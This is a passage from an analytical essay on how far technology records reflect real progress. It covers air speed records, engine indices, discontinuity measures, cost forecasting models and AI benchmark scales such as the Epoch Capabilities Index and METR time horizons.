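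The gains at high altitude were real, since military jets fly there and the record nearly doubled between 1955 and 1959. But comparing 16 with 129 mph a year mostly means comparing low flights with high ones. Rocket planes, which the official series excludes because they could not take off under their own power, had been gaining speed at altitude for years. The Bell X-1 reached 891 mph in 1947, and the U.S. Air Force's *Lt. Col Frank K. "Pete" Everest* credits the Bell X-2 with 1,900 mph in June 1956. That is a rise of about 117 mph a year, almost all of it before the supposed turning point.

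Effort was also uneven, so the dates of some aircraft records reflect rivalry and scheduling as well as engineering. In 1959 the Soviet Union took the speed and altitude records from the United States, and the US Air Force organised what Time's *Records Regained* calls "a major assault" to win them back. That autumn, Air Force headquarters ordered an attempt on a closed-course speed record by 15 December, according to Air Force Test Center's *Operations Plan Serial Number 18-59*. A year earlier, generals had told the pilot of an F-104 fighter that they would like the world speed record in time for Armed Forces Day, according to Vintage Aviation News' *F-104 Starfighter World Speed Record*.

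The 1959 aircraft was a standard type of interceptor, but the team prepared it for the record attempt. They chose its engine carefully and set the fuel supply to the level that had brought the engine to its highest permitted temperature in tests. Time reports that the flight burned off much of the paint and that the aircraft landed with almost empty tanks. The flight beat the Soviet record by 42 mph, or less than 3 percent. Nash's 1952 aircraft, by contrast, had carried a full load of rockets. A pilot on an ordinary mission could therefore use less of the record speed in the 1959 aircraft than in the 1952 one.

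The best way to compare the speed record with ordinary aircraft is to use the cruising speed of airliners. In the mid-1930s, the record was 440 mph and a good airliner cruised at about 200 mph. In 1955, the record was 822 mph and airliners cruised at about 350 mph. The record was a little over twice the speed of an airliner both times, so its growth over those two decades is a fair guide to how much faster air travel became. By 1976, the record was 2,193 mph, nearly four times the cruising speed of jet airliners, which was around 570 mph. Airliners fly at much the same speed today. Concorde was the exception, and only two airlines flew it on regular services.

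The 1976 speed record for crewed jets still stands. It was set by the SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane that was already in service. Officials decided to attempt records with it to celebrate the country's bicentennial, according to Woolen in *Mission Possible*. The startup Hermeus is now building fast jets, and one broke the sound barrier in 2026. Trevithick (2026), in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*, reports that the company hopes its next version will exceed twice the speed of sound, compared with 3.3 times for the SR-71. Hermeus's aircraft carry no crew, so even a faster one could not take the record.

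During this long plateau in the speed record, engineers improved fuel efficiency, which airlines pay for. ICCT's *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2020) found that the fuel new jets burned per tonne-kilometre fell by 2.8 percent a year in the 1980s, or about a quarter over the decade. It then fell by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, and faster again between 2010 and 2019.

In *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, Rosenberg and Thompson measured an airliner's productivity by multiplying its speed by its number of seats. They found that productivity rose enough for the operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft. By this measure, adding seats can raise productivity as much as flying faster. An aircraft with 400 seats that flies at 550 mph produces as much travel per hour as one with 100 seats that flies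 at 2,200 mph, and it is exposed to much less heat from air friction and compression.

The air speed record therefore shows that a crewed jet could fly at 2,193 mph in 1976, and that military jets became much faster at high altitude between 1955 and 1965. Until the mid-1950s, the record also rose roughly in proportion to the speed of airliners. It doesn't support the claim that air travel sped up eightfold after 1956, or that aviation stopped improving after 1976. It also doesn't show that nobody could have built a faster jet, because hardly anyone was willing to pay for one.

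### Measuring several qualities at once

If no single quantity can stand for a technology, one can try to combine several. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (Coccia, 2018) reviews the main methods, including one that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed for military equipment.

*Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972) starts from the fact that engineers trade qualities against each other. At any date, an engine with a given thrust has some minimum weight, and more thrust requires more weight. Plotting the best available combinations gives a curve for two qualities and a surface for more. A new engine on the same surface only makes a different trade-off. Technology has advanced when the whole surface moves, so that engineers can get the same thrust at a lower weight.

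To estimate this movement, Alexander and Nelson took 47 American jet and propeller engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s, and looked for the formula that best predicted an engine's date from its characteristics. They settled on

date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel use) + 11.7 ln(air pressure) + 13 for propeller engines

The date is when the engine passed its qualification test, counted in quarters of a year from late 1942. Temperature refers to the gas entering the turbine, and fuel use is per pound of thrust. Air pressure is the greatest pressure from oncoming air that the engine can handle. The pressure from oncoming air rises with speed and falls with altitude.

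The formula expresses trade-offs between an engine's characteristics in months of progress. An engine with 10 percent more thrust, but otherwise unchanged, counts as about five months more advanced. If it also weighs 10 percent more, it counts as about two months less advanced than the original. A record for thrust would have counted the heavier engine as progress. An engine that passes its test before its predicted date is ahead of its time. Alexander and Nelson found that the two largest manufacturers were about two years ahead of the others.

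Producing these results takes much more data than compiling a record does. The researchers had to find the values of six characteristics for every engine, and some manufacturers supplied theirs in confidence, so outsiders could not fully check the calculation. The formula is also imprecise. About a third of engines can be expected to miss their predicted date by more than 2.4 years.

Alexander and Nelson also made many choices in building the formula. They tried several mathematical forms and kept the one that fitted best. The formula depends most on temperature, where a 10 percent increase is worth nearly four years, although airlines and air forces don't buy temperature for its own sake. Alexander and Nelson kept temperature partly because it may stand in for useful qualities they hadn't measured. They left out cost.

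The formula is a poor guide to whether progress sped up. The latest third of the engines showed weak signs of acceleration, but these disappeared when the researchers raised the date to the power 1.8, and they had no independent way to choose between the two versions. An index in years can show that one engine is ahead of another, but whether the pace looks constant depends largely on the mathematical form chosen for the index.

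American engineers concentrated on higher temperatures and Soviet engineers on the front of the engine, so a formula based on one country's engines might favour that country in a comparison. Alexander and Nelson therefore estimated a second formula from 28 Soviet engines and judged each country's engines by the other's formula. Both comparisons showed an early Soviet lead that ended in the early 1950s. Anyone who chooses weights for an index can run the same check, and a ranking that changes with the weights is less trustworthy.

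Later RAND studies reached mixed conclusions. *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (Nelson and Timson, 1974) found that adding the predicted date improved estimates of engine costs, which suggests that the date measures something real. But *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984) applied similar methods to milling machines, airliners and engines, and concluded that omitted qualities made the results too uncertain to rely on. Alexander's change of view is worth taking seriously because he had helped to create the method.

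### Output per unit of cost or mass

A functional measure is a ratio between what a technology does for its users and something they give up for it, such as fuel per tonne-kilometre or watts of solar panel per dollar. Koh and Magee extend this approach to energy technology in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. Because the measure isn't tied to a particular device, it can continue when one device replaces another. Energy stored per kilogram, for instance, applies to lead batteries, lithium batteries and flywheels.

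Functional measures need data on price or weight as well as performance, and old prices need correcting for inflation. The compiler must also choose what to divide by, because a new battery may store more energy per kilogram but less per dollar. That would be progress for an aircraft but not for a power station.

The starting date can matter as much for a functional measure as it does for a record. Researchers often say that aircraft have become about 70 percent more fuel-efficient since the first jets. Transport & Environment's *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* also includes earlier propeller airliners, and concludes that the last of these used no more fuel than the average jet at the time of the report. The early jets were faster but used more fuel, so much of the later gain only restored the efficiency that had been lost. A functional measure that leaves out speed counts the change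 to jets as a decline.

Functional measures also plateau. An ICCT press release attributes the recent plateau in aircraft fuel efficiency mainly to a lack of new models. Certifications of new aircraft types fell from a peak of six a year in the late 1990s to less than one a year after 2020. The fuel efficiency of new aircraft reflects what manufacturers chose to sell, which may be well behind what they could build.

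### Quality-adjusted prices

Economists often ask how much the price of a product would have changed if its quality had stayed the same. If the price of an aircraft rises by 5 percent a year and its quality by 8 percent, the quality-adjusted price falls by about 3 percent a year. Quality is hard to measure. The usual method, called hedonic, uses market prices to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as range or number of seats. Another method values a new airliner by how much more net revenue it earns for its owner than the old one.

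Both methods have the advantage of basing their weights on what users pay or earn rather than on the compiler's judgment, but they need a great deal of data. The net-revenue method suits airlines because the US government made them publish the operating costs of their equipment, which few industries do. Prices also reflect competition, subsidies and shortages, so a quality-adjusted price can fall even when the technology hasn't changed.

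When data are missing, the answer may depend on an assumption. Dei Rossi (1970), in *Measuring Price and Productivity Change in the Aircraft Industry*, found that the trends in the industry's price and productivity indexes would disappear if quality had improved by about 12 percent a year. That rate would more than triple quality in a decade. Readers who assume a higher or lower rate would draw a different conclusion from the same prices.

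### Why a plain record may still be better

A defender of records can reply that these alternatives are easier to manipulate. A record has one number, one date and public rules, and rivals have good reason to check it. The compiler of an index can try several sets of weights and publish the one that gives the preferred answer. Even researchers who honestly look for the best fit make choices that readers can't easily see, and Alexander and Nelson could not publish all of their data.

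The reply is convincing for measurement but not for the choice of category. The speed of the 1959 interceptor would be hard to fake because radar and cameras tracked it. But rivals can't protect a record whose holder also chooses the task. In quantum factoring, nobody disputes that the two prime factors multiply to give the 600-digit number, but the record holder chose the task.

It makes sense to keep the plain record and add one functional measure that users care about, such as cost per unit of output. If the two agree, an elaborate index would add little. If they diverge, as air speed and fuel use did after 1976, it is worth finding out why before making a claim about the whole technology. An index of several qualities is most useful where designers constantly trade one quality for another, provided that its compiler fixes the weights in advance and also publishes the results under other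 reasonable weights. The same tests apply to AI benchmark scores.

| Test | Air speed | Quantum factoring | Silicon cell efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users value the quantity | Airlines did until about 1960 | Yes, if others choose the number | Yes, but they value price more |
| No other qualities sacrificed | Fails for some records | Fails: works only on special numbers | Mostly passes |
| Stable gap between best and typical | Passes until the mid-1950s | No typical result exists | Small gap today |
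| Steady effort and rules | Fails from 1955 | Fails | Rules pass; effort unknown |
| Not staged | Partly fails | Fails | Mostly passes |
| No physical limit near | Heat is a practical limit | Passes | Fails |
| Likely error | Overstates from 1955 to 1965, understates after 1976 | Overstates | Understates |

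## Measuring rates, sudden jumps and forecasts

Once a record seems representative of its technology, one can measure how fast it has risen, check whether a new result came earlier than the trend predicted, and forecast the record's future values. Each calculation starts from an estimate of the earlier trend, and the choice of trend usually affects the result more than the arithmetic that follows.

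### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts sizes a sudden jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. In its example, a series stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only 5 years, so the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years. In general:

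discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier rate per year − years since the old record

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records.

The yttrium superconductor of 1987 raised the record by 58 K in one year. At the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, that rise would have taken 141 years, so the jump was 140 years. But the earlier rate includes the lanthanum compound of 1986, which was itself 26 years ahead of its trend. Excluding that compound lowers the earlier rate to 0.31 K a year, based on the rise from 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, and increases the jump to almost 190 years.

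The formula subtracts the years that passed, so a century's worth of progress made at once after a century without any does not count as a jump. The superconducting record set at ordinary pressure in 2026, after 33 years without a new one, came about 22 years later than it would have at the average rate of progress from 1911 to 1993.

Researchers at AI Impacts reconsider the trend at each new data point. They treat it as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. After one surprisingly large advance they keep the old rate, but after two in a row they start a new, faster trend. They therefore record a lasting speedup first as one or two sudden jumps.

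Many past trends are too irregular for a jump to mean much. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust".

### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts applied this method to 38 trends.

| Size of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years | 88 | 20 |
| Over a century | 39 | 15 |
| Over ten years and robust | 20 | 16 |
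| Over a century and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can cause jumps in several series. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was over a century ahead of the previous trend in both the speed of passenger travel and the speed of military weapon delivery. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but those gains didn't count in either series until an aircraft could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic.

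AI Impacts treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected around ninety suggestions, partly by asking the public and offering a bounty, and partly by searching the web for images of abrupt graphs.

Most of the jumps also came from trends that followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Sixteen trends of this kind produced 73 of the 88 jumps, while six that came closer to measuring what the product was for produced two. This fits the suggestion, made earlier about explosives, that progress is smoother in whatever people care about most. Overlapping series exaggerate the contrast, though, since four of the sixteen measure the heights of structures.

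AI Impacts tested two AI series and found no jump of ten years in either. The first was the ImageNet competition, in which programs label images. In 2010 and 2011 every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images, and in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a jump of three years for the error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal. The last two scales are more plausible, because cutting errors from 50 to 49 percent is easier than cutting them from 2 to 1 percent. None of the three figures is strong evidence, because the earlier trend rests on only two years of results, 2010 and 2011.

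The second series was the rating of the best chess program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Its most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a strong new program took the lead just as the Swedish testers moved some programs to faster computers. The average program on their list gained 120 points at that time, and the Swedish record rose by roughly 120 points more than the records on other lists, whose testers had not changed their computers. So part of this small jump came from the faster computers.

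A threshold in years is also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. If a quantity grows by 1 percent a year, a result one year after the last record needs to be only about 12 percent better than that record to count as a ten-year jump. If the quantity doubles every year, the result has to be 2,048 times better. AI could therefore change a great deal within a year or two without producing a jump by this definition.

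### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, measured 22,990 tons by the formula the British then used for cargo capacity. The Duke of Wellington, a record-setting British warship of 1852, measured 3,759 tons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a proxy for all ships, because no long series covering every kind of ship was available. The proxy seems reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

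The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight. Those figures imply warships had been growing by only about 0.4 percent a year. A later starting date gives a faster trend and a smaller jump. The tonnage record grew by 0.8 percent a year from 1804 to 1852, which would make the jump about 210 years, and by 1.5 percent a year from 1839 to 1852, which would make it a little under 120.

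The growth of warships was itself speeding up, and a hyperbola describes that better:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative, so c × year + d falls in a straight line. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts ships of unlimited size. The Great Eastern appeared 11 years before that date, so it could be at most 11 years ahead of the curve. A ship ten times larger would have had almost exactly the same score. On this curve AI Impacts gets a jump of 11 years for tonnage and 13 for weight. The navy's ships produce no jumps of over ten years in tonnage on this curve, compared with eleven on the usual linear and exponential trends.

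Neither curve is clearly right. The hyperbola fits the records well until about 1860 but cannot continue past 1869. The exponential has no such limit but misses the acceleration. A report of such a jump should give its size under each plausible curve and, in this case, note that the hyperbola limits how large that size can be.

Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, measured the jump by how long the record stood. No passenger ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, so its record stood for 41 years. This measure doesn't require a curve, but nobody can calculate it until someone breaks the record. It also depends on whether anyone wants to break the record. The Great Eastern appears to have lost money, which gave other shipowners little reason to build a ship as long.

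Changing the scale can have as much effect as changing the curve. Sempere also studied the shortest time taken to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight was 1 year ahead of the trend on a linear scale, which counts every hour saved equally, and 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, which counts every halving of the time equally. The first circumnavigation by aircraft that Sempere counts, in 1931, was 11 years ahead on the linear scale and 40.5 on the logarithmic one. The logarithmic scale makes more sense here, because a straight-line trend in hours soon predicts negative travel times.

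### Fitting a line through records

Many forecasters fit a straight line to all the points in a trend, whereas AI Impacts uses only the first and last. If forecasters fit the line only to record-setting results, one lucky early result can ruin the fit.

If the best result in a field rises steadily from 10 in the first year to 80 in the eighth, every year brings a record, and a line fitted to the records rises by 10 a year. If a fluke in the first year had scored 55 instead of 10, the results of the next four years, from 20 to 50, would not be records. A line fitted to the four records (55, 60, 70 and 80) would rise by only 3.0 a year, compared with about 6.3 for a line fitted to all eight results. The record line is flatter because the fluke raises its start and also excludes the later results that would have partly offset the fluke.

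Resampling the data shows how serious this problem is. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, had figures for 39 quantum computers built from superconducting circuits. They drew 39 entries at random, allowing repeats, picked out the records among them and fitted lines to those. They did this 1,000 times. Each draw has about a 36 percent chance of missing any given machine, and when it misses a fluke, the results that the fluke had hidden can become records again. The spread of the 1,000 forecasts shows how much they depend on a single machine. The resampling has to come before picking out the records, or the hidden results can't return. It replaces a falsely precise answer with a range, though the fluke remains in most of the samples.

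To estimate when a quantum computer could break standard RSA encryption, Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated two records, the number of qubits and the error rate, and combined them. Their 90 percent range ran from mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median in early 2050. When they tested the method on earlier years, nine of ten results fell within the 90 percent range.

But the range covers only the uncertainty that resampling can reveal. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 made the forecast substantially earlier, and fitting all the machines instead of only the records made it far later. Sevilla and Riedel preferred the records because many laboratories build machines without trying to set a record, and many such machines would lower a line fitted to all the data. They still considered their forecast optimistic, partly because designers may have to accept a higher error rate to get more qubits,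 so one machine may not be able to match both records.

### Costs as a random walk

A fitted line treats every departure from the trend as temporary. If a price is unusually low this year, the line predicts that it will return to normal next year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that departures last. In their model, a random walk with drift, the cost of a technology changes as follows:

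y(now) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change in y per year (the drift), and the shocks are random with standard deviation s. The forecast starts from today's y and adds the average yearly change over the past m years for each year ahead. That average depends only on the first and last values of y, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between them. AI Impacts' two-point method is therefore the natural one if progress is a random walk.

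The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next t years add up, which contributes s²t to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance s²/m, and extending it over t years multiplies the mistake by t, which contributes s²t²/m. Together they give approximately:

error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

With s = 0.15, ten years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × 7.5, or 0.17, and its square root is 0.41. The forecast will therefore typically be wrong by a factor of e^0.41, or about 1.5. If the cost has been falling by nearly 10 percent a year, the central forecast is 61 percent of today's cost, and the typical range is from 40 to 91 percent. The typical error grows to a factor of 2.0 for a forecast ten years ahead and 3.2 for one twenty years ahead.

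Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the six most recent years of data available at that date, and compared them with what happened. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The simple formula ignores that a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Their corrected version raises the predicted typical error in the example from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.7.

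Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. On average, s was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so the s of 0.15 for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 percent a year, would probably be too low for something that halves in price every year. The test also involves some hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole period. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

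*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compares forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. It finds that using production makes forecasts only slightly better, and that the two methods usually err in the same direction.

The random walk fits records less well than costs. With a drift of −0.10 and an s of 0.15, the model implies that a cost will rise in about one year out of four, whereas a record never gets worse. A record stays the same, sometimes for decades, and then improves in a sudden jump.

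The formula would have failed badly for the record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure, which rose by 18 K in 2026. In 2025, ten years of data would have given a drift of zero and an s of zero, so the formula would have predicted no change for the next year, with a margin of error of zero.

The drift is also easy to get wrong if one measures it only up to the latest record. A forecaster in 2025 who extended this record's rapid rise from 1986 to 1993 would have ignored all the years since 1993, when the record did not change. Where the data survive, it is better to apply the model to each year's best result, whether or not it set a record.

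### Forecasting the next record

As a record moves in steps, one can forecast separately when the next step will come and how large it will be. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this for speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 25 categories with at least 50 records each, 1,731 records in all. The improvements shrank as a power of the number of records so far:

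ln(R_k / R_(k+1)) ≈ A × k^β

R_k is the time of the kth record. Over the first 50 records, β averaged −0.93, so the typical improvement nearly halves each time the number of records doubles. By these estimates, the first improvement is about 8 percent, the tenth about 1 percent and the fortieth about 0.3 percent. Each category has its own A and β, but the model assumes that these vary around a common average. Data from other categories can therefore help estimate A and β for a category with few records.

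Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of every later improvement. The average error was 0.59 percent, compared with 0.77 percent for a forecast of no change. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the model's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 3.20 percent against 3.33 percent, because no model predicted a few huge improvements.

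This test favours the model because it counts only occasions when the record improved, and a forecast of no change is always wrong on those. Erdil and Sevilla also ran a fairer test, in which they predicted the record eight weeks ahead, whether or not anyone would break it by then, by simulating the waits between records as well as the improvements. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, the model's error was 3.17 percent, against 3.99 percent for a forecast of no change. That is a real gain, since a forecast of no change is hard to beat at short range. However, neither version of the model can predict the sudden switch from slow to fast progress that occasionally happens in a speedrun.

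The same equation is of little help in predicting the fastest possible time. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so quickly that the record approaches a fixed time above zero; otherwise, it eventually falls towards zero. The estimates for individual games cluster around −0.93 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is too close to −1 to tell which case applies. Nobody can finish a game in zero time, so the power law must eventually fail for any game with a β above −1.

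### From speedruns to AI benchmarks

The AI part of Erdil and Sevilla's study is now mostly of historical interest, because its data end in November 2021. They fitted a similar model to 254 benchmarks, leaving out the last improvement on each, and used it to predict the size of that improvement. The average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for a forecast of no change, although here again the test included only cases where an improvement had happened. Improvements shrank more slowly than in speedruns, with a β of about −0.57, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that most benchmarks were far from their limits. They estimated that at most one improvement in fifty would be more than ten times the usual size.

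Those limits came sooner than the slow shrinkage suggested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that models came close to the maximum score within months on some tests that their designers had expected to last for years. A benchmark can show little further progress once scores are near the maximum, so later forecasters have looked for measures that outlast any single test.

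Chatbots can be rated by having people vote between rival chatbots' answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts this rating from models' release dates, then converts it into scores on tests of programming and computer security. In trials on past data, this method came second among those compared. The researchers chose it anyway because nearly every public model has such a rating, while developers of most leading models no longer reveal how much computation they used for training.

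*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into one scale and fits a line to the models that set records on release. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units by October 2028, about twice the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The interval implies a range of 1.35 to 2.0 units, but it covers only uncertainty about the past slope. The researchers also held back the data after October 2024. Every record in that period came from a reasoning model, a kind of model that had only just appeared. A line fitted to earlier records cannot be used to predict when such a change will come.

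The assumed curve matters as much here as it did for the Great Eastern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability. METR fitted an exponential to these horizons, which predicts an ever faster rise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits S-shaped curves, one for models' basic abilities and one for reasoning, and predicts a plateau in the near future. The plateau is largely an assumption, because every S-curve flattens and the model allows further progress only if another breakthrough starts a new curve. Leading models have continued to improve since the study appeared in February 2026. A close fit to past results could not have shown which forecast was right, because the two differ mainly after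 the data end.

A new version of a test can also change the measured rate. When METR updated its time-horizon test, seven AI systems had scores on both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that differences between these systems' log time horizons were about 21 percent larger on the new version. Progress that doubles the horizon every six months on the old test would therefore double it about every five months on the new one. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Anyone joining the two series should first check whether an apparent speed-up begins where the new version does.

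Participants in an AI Digest survey combined trends with their own judgment to predict how AI would develop during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue.

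## What the best AI benchmark score measures

A forecast that AI will gain a certain number of points a year assumes that every point is the same size. AI researchers plot records on five main types of vertical axis, and a unit means something different on each. In the table, logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at x = 0.

| Measure | Formula | Type of scale | One unit |
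|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 100 × right answers / questions | ratio for the test, ordinal for ability | one question in a hundred |
| Elo rating (R) | P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) | interval | 0.6 percent better odds of winning |
| ECI (C) | score = logistic(a(C − D)) | interval, if the assumed curve is right | a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
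| Time horizon (h) | P(success) = logistic(b(log h − log t)) | ratio, in human working time | one minute, or one doubling on a logarithmic chart |
| Prediction loss | average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that came next) | ratio | a probability 2.7 times lower |

### Percentages and ratings

A percentage score measures the share of questions a model answered correctly, so zero means none and a model that scores 40 percent got twice as many right as one that scores 20 percent. The scores only rank models by ability and don't show how much better one is than another, just as a pupil who gets six out of ten maths questions right isn't 50 percent better at maths than one who gets four.

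Scores at the ends of the scale are unreliable too. On questions with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25 percent, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT.

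Elo ratings are calculated from the results of contests. Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, a player 100 points ahead wins 64 percent of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins 91 percent. Elo ratings have no true zero, but a rating R can be converted to a measure of strength that does, 10^(R/400). A player with twice the strength on this scale has twice the odds of winning against any opponent, and doubling strength takes about 120 rating points.

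This makes Elo an excellent scale for chess, where the goal is to win. Chatbot leaderboards use the same mathematics, but a "win" there means a voter preferred one answer to another. If a model leads a rival by 120 points, voters prefer its answers about twice as often as the rival's. That doesn't mean the model is twice as good at writing software, or even that it is better at it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

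No single benchmark covers both the weak models of 2023 and the strong ones of 2026. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method behind the ECI, its researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They joined these fragments with a model that psychologists had developed for comparing pupils who sat different exams:

score = logistic(a(C − D))

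Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The equation is almost the same as Elo's, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

A benchmark's steepness determines how wide a range of models it can tell apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

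| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

One point of ECI multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^a, where a depends on the benchmark. A point raises the odds by 8 percent on WeirdML and by 23 percent on ARC-AGI.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce all the known scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 10 to every C and D leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Epoch AI fixes both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the original scale, these models had 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 is therefore 46 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale but 15 percent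 higher on Epoch AI's, so percentage growth is as meaningless for the ECI as it is for chess ratings.

Epoch AI has since replaced the original fitting method, which produced a single best value for each model, with a Bayesian one. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for every quantity and reports the average and a 90 percent interval for each model. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the ends carry little information. But it still assumes the logistic curve, so its intervals don't account for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

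The ECI record rose twice in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took it to 169, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a line to the 13 records that reasoning models set between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new record was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but just inside the interval.

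Three months earlier the same trend had looked slow. In mid-August the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, two points below the line. The measured rate of progress here depends far more on the period chosen than on small differences in the scores. It was 2.5 points a year from late April to mid-August, and about 27 from June to November. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so the November scores may not be on exactly the same scale as the August ones, but no plausible adjustment would make the two rates agree.

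### Time horizons

METR estimates time horizons from AI systems' results on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. For each model it fits

P(success) = logistic(b(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, b the steepness and h the model's 50 percent time horizon. Suppose that h is eight hours, the logarithms are to base 2 and b is 0.7. The model then has a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, a 67 percent chance for four hours and 80 percent for two. Its 80 percent horizon is thus a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

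This is the ECI equation again, with log h for capability and log t for difficulty. The important difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR measures it by timing people. METR's scale therefore has an anchor outside AI, and anybody can understand its unit, time.

The anchor depends somewhat on which people are timed. METR's own engineers did some maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the times. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons.

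That doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. It could not rerun some of the others because their developers had withdrawn them.

Even so, the measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four fitted equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 if growth keeps accelerating. The same analysis argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

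### Prediction loss

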